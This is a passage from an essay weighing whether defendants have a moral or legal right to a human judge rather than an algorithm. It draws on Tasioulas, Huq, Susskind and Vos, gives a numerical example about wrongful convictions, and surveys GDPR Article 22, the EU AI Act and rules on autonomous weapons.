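If the ministry wanted the second court to be merciful, it could tell the machine to always choose the lowest sentence in the justified range. Every fraudster of this kind would get twelve months, and the ministry would have reduced the penalty for fraud. It could have the machine shorten one sentence in ten at random, but that would be a lottery. Or it could order twelve months for anyone who is sincerely sorry. A sincerely sorry man who got eighteen months could appeal, and if he won, the court would be giving him what he was owed.

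Algorithms may be able to apply some kinds of mercy. *The Compassionate Computer Algorithms, Sentencing, and Mercy*, a chapter that makes a preliminary attempt to bring mercy into algorithmic sentencing, distinguishes "justice" mercy from "pure" mercy. "Justice" mercy fits the punishment more closely to the person, for example by taking six months off the sentence of a man with a sick mother. This is arguably a form of justice, and a machine can apply it to everyone in his position. "Pure" mercy is a gift to which nobody is entitled, and it is much harder to write into a rule because the rule would create an entitlement.

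But developers no longer have to write such rules. The ministry could give a language model the range and let it choose. Suppose the model reads a man's letter, chooses twelve months, and states that eighteen would have been equally justified. Tasioulas would deny that this is mercy because, he would say, a robot has no values or character of its own and cannot respond to a plea "as one human being to another". No machine can meet that last condition, by definition. The rest of his objection would not apply to a machine that had settled values and could revise them.

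A better objection is that the machine may not know what it is giving. Someone who hands out banknotes he believes are worthless is not being generous. If six months in a cell mean nothing to the machine, its leniency seems no more generous than that. A judge who could go to prison herself has some idea of what she is sparing the man, which supports the claim that role-reversibility helps people to be merciful.

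Mercy does not necessarily require a judge to be subject to the same law. Jews, Christians and Muslims call God merciful, although nobody can put God on trial. Seneca wrote *On Mercy* for the emperor Nero, whom no Roman court could try while he held power. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the work as the first example of the "mirror of the prince", a genre of advice to rulers. Seneca warned that cruel rulers are seldom safe, but he plainly thought that a man above the law could show mercy. A merciful judge probably needs to understand what punishment means to the person facing it. Being liable to punishment is one way to gain that understanding, but there may be others.

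Mercy could also come from someone other than the judge. The Cato Institute reports the views of two US federal judges, Stephanos Bibas and Richard Sullivan. Bibas cites studies in which people generally thought forgiveness was relevant to sentencing. Sullivan thinks limits on judges' mercy are appropriate, because the eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone assigned clemency to the executive and the president's power to pardon reflects that division. If Sullivan is right, a country could let the machine pass sentence and have a person decide whether to shorten it. The second man could then ask for mercy from someone who might one day need it too. But she would know him only from his file, while a judge at his trial would have seen his face when he talked about his mother.

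## From a moral reason to a requirement: weight, scope and the law

The ministry had reasons to give the second man a human judge, who could have heard him talk about his mother, answered to him for his sentence and perhaps shown him mercy. But a ministry has good reasons to do many things that nobody can demand of it, such as heating the corridor where defendants wait. To show that it *ought* to have given him a human judge, the second man has to show that it had a duty to do so, and to show that it wronged him, he has to show that he had a right to one.

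### From a reason to a right

Strength alone doesn't turn a reason into a duty. A gifted violinist may have a much stronger reason to keep playing than to return a library book. Yet nobody has grounds to complain if she gives up the violin, while the library can fairly demand its book. A duty also still applies when it is inconvenient. She has to return the book even if it is raining, though not on the afternoon her father has a heart attack.

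People owe some duties to nobody in particular. The owner of a medieval barn may have a duty not to pull it down, but he would not wrong any particular person by doing so. If he has promised a tenant the use of the barn, he owes it to her to keep the promise, and she can complain if he breaks it or release him from it. The philosopher Joseph Raz held that a person has a *right* when one of her interests is reason enough to place someone else under a duty. On this account, the second man has a right to a human judge only if his own interest in having one is important enough to bind the ministry, whatever judges cost.

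Some arguments for human judges are better than others at supporting a requirement. The claims that a court owes a defendant attention and that someone should answer to him for his sentence both concern his interests, so they could support a right to a human judge. The worry that citizens will lose the habit of moral judgment could at most support a duty to the public. The chance of mercy supports neither very well, because mercy is a gift and nobody can demand it.

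Turning a moral right into a *legal* right needs further justification. For example, people have a moral right that their friends keep their secrets, but hardly anyone wants to make that a legal right.

### The case for the right

In his 2023 lecture, Tasioulas made a case for a human right to a human decision, based on dignity and rational autonomy. Such a right could require officials to let people opt out of an automated procedure, to let them appeal an automated decision to a person, or to avoid automation altogether, whatever the people affected prefer.

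Tasioulas doesn't think the right covers every decision. Controlling traffic lights is probably too trivial, and a man who lets ChatGPT run his love life doesn't violate anyone's human rights. Tasioulas mentions killing, imprisonment, hiring and firing, and university admission as candidates, but doesn't give a definitive list. He thinks the case for a human is stronger when a decision seriously affects someone and involves balancing different values, so that reasonable people could disagree about it. Sentencing a fraudster meets both conditions, while calculating a pension usually meets only the first.

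Susienka reaches a similar conclusion from her argument about dignity. She thinks people have a right to a human decision in at least some high-stakes cases, most likely those about liberty, health and relationships, and that the public should deliberate about which cases qualify.

Anyone who proposes a new right should explain why existing rights are not enough, as Tasioulas accepts. The European Convention on Human Rights already guarantees a hearing before an independent and impartial tribunal. Sir Geoffrey Vos discussed this guarantee in *Are rights sufficiently human in the age of the machine?* (Vos, 2024), a lecture he gave as head of civil justice in England and Wales. He doubts that it covers the problem, because it may become possible to demonstrate that a machine is fair and impartial. If he is right, the second man would probably lose under the Convention, since his machine is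 as impartial as the first man's judge.

Tasioulas also suggests that part of the right may be a right to live in a society that reserves *enough* important decisions for people, where the society has some freedom to choose which ones. This is easier to defend than a right to a human in every serious case, but it helps the second man less. If his country kept human judges for murder and child custody cases and used machines for fraud, it might have reserved enough.

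### Huq's alternative

Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, thinks the right to a human decision lacks a good foundation. *A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) retells the story of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who could not get federal housing assistance because an automated background check had flagged her by mistake. The mistake came to light only because one conscientious person looked into it. Taylor needed a correct background check, so her story supports human decisions less than it seems to. A better program would have served her just as well, and a careless official would not have helped.

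Huq considers four grounds for the right: accuracy across the whole population, a person's interest in taking part and offering reasons, machines' failure to treat people as individuals or give reasoned judgments, and the wider effect on society, especially on who holds power. He concludes that none of them justifies a general right. He also points out that people design every machine and choose what it learns from, so a demand for any human involvement at all is too easy to satisfy. The demand makes more sense if it requires a person to be involved when the machine deals with the particular case. This is close to Tasioulas's distinction between a judge, who answers for one verdict, and designers, who answer for a system.

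Huq would replace the right to a human decision with a right to a *well-calibrated machine decision*. Statisticians call a risk score well calibrated if, for example, about 30% of the people it rates at 30% go on to reoffend. Huq uses the term more broadly, to include due process, privacy and equality. In a short version for Psyche, he describes the right as a claim to a good instrument, not to a correct decision in one's own case. He is wary of individual appeals. If mostly wealthy parents appeal against low grades that their children deserved, and human reviewers give in, the appeals will add mistakes. This is a problem for the second of Tasioulas's duties.

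Insisting on human decisions can also lead to worse results. In 2018, community pressure led the city of Flint, Michigan, to stop using a highly effective machine-learning tool that located defective water pipes. The people who took over found defective pipes at a far lower rate. Residents may have had good reason to distrust their officials, but the arguments from dignity and solidarity do not apply here, because choosing where to dig does not involve judging anyone.

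Huq and Tasioulas agree more than they seem to. Huq would keep machines out of decisions that involve ethical or otherwise morally charged judgments, and sentencing someone looks like a clear example. Susienka even cites him as an advocate of the right to a human decision, which he is not. But Huq presents the problem as a technical limit of predictive tools, and he was writing in 2020 about systems that score and classify people. If the limit is technical, better engineering could remove it, and Huq would then no longer support keeping these decisions for humans.

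Solove and Matsumi (2024) raise a problem for Huq's proposal by arguing that automated systems rely too much on what can be counted, and that this changes the decision itself. Even a perfect prediction of whether a fraudster will offend again doesn't establish what he deserves, so a well-calibrated machine can still decide his case on the wrong basis.

The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* describes Huq's proposal as a right to better decisions, whether humans or machines make them. Such a right could work against human judges, because if the machine were more accurate, the first man would be the one with a complaint.

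### Six innocent people

Suppose, then, that a human court wrongly convicts 8 of every 1,000 defendants and a machine court wrongly convicts 2, and that the two are equally good at convicting the guilty. A law that requires human judges would then result in six more wrongful convictions for every 1,000 defendants.

Whether that price is worth paying depends on how much good a human hearing does. If *h* is the value of one human hearing and *w* is the badness of one wrongful conviction, the law is justified on balance only if

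1,000 × *h* ≥ 6 × *w*

In other words, about 167 human hearings must be worth at least as much as preventing one wrongful conviction. Suppose a wrongful conviction means eighteen months in prison and does no other harm. Eighteen months divided by 167 is a little over three days, so the average defendant would have to value a human hearing at least as much as being spared three days in prison for something he didn't do. A real wrongful conviction usually also takes away a person's job and good name, so he would have to value the hearing even more. Some defendants would still think the trade fair, but presumably not all.

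The average also obscures who bears the risk. Everyone gets a human hearing, but only the innocent can be wrongly convicted. If 100 of the 1,000 defendants are innocent, each of them has an 8% chance of conviction in the human court and a 2% chance in the machine court. The 900 guilty defendants get a human hearing without this risk, while six more innocent people go to prison than would in the machine court.

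Some philosophers think we should not add up small benefits to many people and weigh the total against a grave harm to a few. In an example by T. M. Scanlon, an accident at a television station leaves a technician receiving painful electric shocks, and the station can free him only by interrupting a football match. Scanlon thinks it should free him at once, however many people are watching. By the same reasoning, a thousand human hearings could not justify convicting six innocent people unless each hearing matters a good deal in itself. A supporter of human judges can say that it does matter to someone facing prison, and that the country only exposes people to a risk, as it does when it builds a road, rather than picking out six victims. But the ministry could run the files of everyone the human court had convicted through the machine and identify those it would have acquitted. It would be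 hard to tell those prisoners that they were serving their sentences for the sake of a general benefit.

Someone who believes the right is *absolute* would say that a state may never let a machine condemn a person, however many mistakes that would prevent, just as the police may never torture suspects, however many crimes that would solve. Kant's idea that dignity has no price does not clearly support this view, because the six innocent people have dignity too. The absolutist can answer that a court which makes an honest mistake about a person does not treat him with contempt. That answer is less reassuring once the country knows how to avoid most of the mistakes. Few people would still insist on a human court if it wrongly convicted 80 people in every thousand.

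The sum also leaves out a third option, which is to imprison people only when the judge and the machine both find them guilty. An innocent person would then go to prison only if both were wrong about him, which would happen at most twice in a thousand trials. The judge would have to reach her verdict before seeing the machine's, since people tend to defer to machines. More guilty people would go free, but every defendant would have a human hearing, and no more innocent people would go to prison than if the machine decided alone.

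### Waiting for a judge, or doing without one

That arrangement would not help a country with too few judges. Tasioulas cites an estimate by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, that only 46% of the world's people live under the protection of the rule of law, partly because of cost and delay. A right to a human judge can make delay worse. If the second man had to wait two years in custody for a human judge, he would serve more than his eighteen months before anyone sentenced him.

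Susienka replies that if governments use machines to clear a backlog, they have less reason to hire and train people, and an emergency measure becomes permanent. This is a sensible warning to governments, but it would be hard to justify keeping today's defendants in custody to press ministers to appoint more judges.

Susienka would let people have an AI judge if they want one. Whether a defendant may give up the human judge depends on whose interest the requirement serves. If the ministry owes him a human judge, he can release it from that duty, as the tenant can release the owner of the barn. If citizens owe it to one another to judge in person, as the arguments from self-government suggest, he cannot waive the requirement on his own, just as he cannot choose to be tried in secret.

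Consent can also mean very little. Vos expects that companies and governments would obtain it routinely, as websites do for cookies. The problem is worse for a defendant in custody, who may agree to a machine's decision only to get out sooner, much as some innocent people plead guilty to go home. A richer defendant who is out on bail can wait for a human.

Choosing a human judge might even count against him. In the example, innocent defendants are four times as likely to be convicted by a human, so many of them would choose the machine. Prosecutors might then suspect anyone who asked for a human judge. A country that offered the choice would have to hide the defendant's decision from whoever decides the case.

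### How long a moral limit lasts

Daniel Susskind doubts that most moral limits on automation will survive. He thinks that if an argument for keeping a human gives any weight to outcomes, some level of machine performance must be high enough to outweigh it. In his view, only an argument that gives outcomes no weight could last, and he expects even people who hold such a view to find it harder to maintain as machines improve.

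However, a reason that does not depend on outcomes can still be outweighed by them. The man's reason for wanting a judge who answers to him is a pure process reason, since it does not rest on results, but most people who accept it would set it aside to save enough innocent people. Tasioulas and Susienka both allow for this. Susskind's conclusion is therefore a problem for nearly everyone in the debate except the absolutists, who hold that no outcome could outweigh such a reason.

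But it may be too pessimistic about courts. A machine can prevent at most the wrongful convictions that human judges make, eight in a thousand in the example. So even against a perfect machine, the law is justified if 125 human hearings matter as much as preventing one wrongful conviction. Someone who thinks 100 hearings matter that much can still prefer human judges however accurate machines become, without believing in an absolute right. Machines may also make courts faster and cheaper, but there is a limit to how good the results of a trial can be. Medicine has no such obvious limit, since a machine might cure diseases that no doctor can treat.

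### Five tasks compared

The three sources Susskind names do not apply equally to every task. The table gives a rough judgment of how strongly each favours a human.

| Task | Dignity and moral judgment | Responsibility | Solidarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentencing | Strong: a sentence condemns a particular person | Strong: he can ask for the reasons behind it | Strong: judge and judged live under the same law |
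| Diagnosis | Weak: finding a tumour is not a moral verdict | Moderate: someone should answer for mistakes | Weak for reading a scan, stronger for choosing a treatment |
| Hiring | Moderate: applicants want someone to consider them | Moderate: they may want to challenge a refusal | Weak: employer and applicant may never meet again |
| Care | Moderate: much of care is attention | Moderate: a neglected patient needs someone to blame | Strong where company is what the patient needs |
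| Killing in war | Disputed: many ordinary weapons show no respect either | Strong: a wrongful killing calls for someone to answer | Weak: the two sides are trying to kill each other |

Sentencing is the only decision that scores highly in every column, so it is not a typical example, even though much of the debate is about judges. In employment, the reasons for requiring a human are probably stronger for dismissal than for hiring. Unlike an applicant, an employee of twenty years has a relationship with the firm, and if a machine dismissed her overnight, that relationship would end without anyone having to face her.

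Care is the hardest case to classify. Susskind distinguishes understanding what another person feels from feeling it with them, and thinks machines have made great progress with the first and none with the second. If a dying woman wants the company of someone who will also die one day, a machine can't do the job equally well, because the job is to provide that company. The assumption of equal performance then fails, so we don't need a process reason to explain what is missing. That doesn't mean humans should do all the caring. An old man may prefer a machine to wash him because he would be embarrassed in front of a nurse, and in his case dignity seems to be a reason to use the machine.

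Vos arranges legal decisions along a similar range, from largely mechanical ones, such as calculating benefits or damages for lost earnings, to decisions about whether to take a child from its parents, switch off life support, or treat a murder less seriously because of provocation. He thinks most people would find it inconceivable to give the latter to a machine, because they depend on empathy. He admits that it is hard to say exactly which decisions depend on it. Even someone who gets less in damages than she expected may be upset, and may want a person to have understood why.

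### What European law requires

The best-known legal version of the right is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. It gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing, if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Vos traces the idea to a French law of 1978. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent, but people can usually still ask for a human to step in. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) links a fine of €825 million against Uber to Article 22.

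The second man could not rely on the GDPR's rule, because the GDPR does not cover criminal proceedings. A companion directive has a similar rule for criminal justice but lets national laws make exceptions. French law would help him more, because it forbids courts to base a decision about someone's conduct on automated processing meant to evaluate aspects of the person's personality. This is an outright ban, the third of Tasioulas's duties, though it might not cover a machine that judged only what the man had done.

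Article 22 may change. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, objects that the European Commission wants to move away from a general ban and make automated decisions easier. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed an early draft from the Council, which represents the member states, because it appeared to drop that change (*Assessment of the first draft*, 2026). The member states settled their negotiating position on the wider package on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Talks with the European Parliament will begin once its members have agreed their own position, so Article 22 stands for now (The Brussels Times, *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*). The UK has already relaxed its version. Under a 2025 act, organisations may automate most significant decisions if people can contest the result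 and ask for a human to intervene. In Tasioulas's terms, this is closer to a right of appeal than to a right to opt out.

A bigger weakness is the word "solely". Vos reports that a French judge, Marc Clément, thinks officials can easily get around such rules by letting a machine do the work and "advise" a person. An official who signs a machine's schedule of a thousand pension decisions has formally made them all. The EU's highest court made such evasion harder in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. But a court cannot easily tell how heavily somebody relied on a machine, and Vos expects that there will soon be neither the time nor the money to check the machine's work.

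The EU's AI Act instead regulates the AI systems themselves. It classifies systems that help judges research and apply the law as "high risk", so courts may use them only under strict conditions. Developers must design these systems so that people can understand their limits, avoid relying on them too much and override them. According to the act's preamble, a human must still make the final decision. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but lawmakers have postponed them. De Smedt (2026), in *Digital Omnibus On AI*, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for stand-alone systems, and Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* links that date to the list that includes court systems. The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, according to AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator.

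Vos would go further and consider a fundamental right to "material human consideration" of decisions that require empathy. "Material" is meant to exclude an official who only signs the decision. The proposal resembles Susienka's demand that someone bear the weight of a decision, and a court would have the same problem finding out whether anyone had done so.

### Judges, prescriptions and weapons

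Judges have also made rules for themselves. The judiciary of England and Wales first published guidance on AI in 2023. It allows some uses but keeps judges answerable by holding them personally responsible for whatever they issue in their name. The same year, the Federal Court of Canada promised not to use AI to make its judgments without first consulting the public. This commitment gives citizens the kind of say that Susienka wants them to have.

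In the United States, the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled in 2016 that a computer-generated risk score may not be the determining factor in deciding whether an offender can safely remain in the community. Huq takes this to mean that a human judge must stay involved. In 2022 the White House published a blueprint under which people could opt out of automated systems in favour of a human "where appropriate". Tasioulas found it remarkable that the United States and the EU seemed to be converging on a right to a human decision. They now seem further from converging, because the blueprint never had legal force and the Commission wants to loosen Article 22.

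A government could also reduce human review in stages. Suppose a state lets an AI system prescribe acne creams. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews prescriptions after they are issued for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample. Her job is to catch mistakes, so she is needed less as evidence builds that the system is accurate. If patients had a process reason to want a doctor's decision, the 501st patient would have as much reason as the first. For acne cream, they probably have little or no such reason. A court that reduced its judges' role in the same way would be assuming that accuracy is the only reason to have human judges.

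Governments have been discussing autonomous weapons under a UN convention on conventional weapons since 2014. In 2023 they asked a group of experts to draft elements of a possible agreement before a review conference in 2026. Many governments want any agreement to require human judgment or control over the use of force, but they disagree about what that means, and because they decide by consensus, one country can block a treaty. American policy already requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". That wording allows an officer to choose a target after studying it for an hour, and perhaps also allows another to approve a list drawn up by software, though only the first officer could explain to a dead man's family why she decided to kill him.
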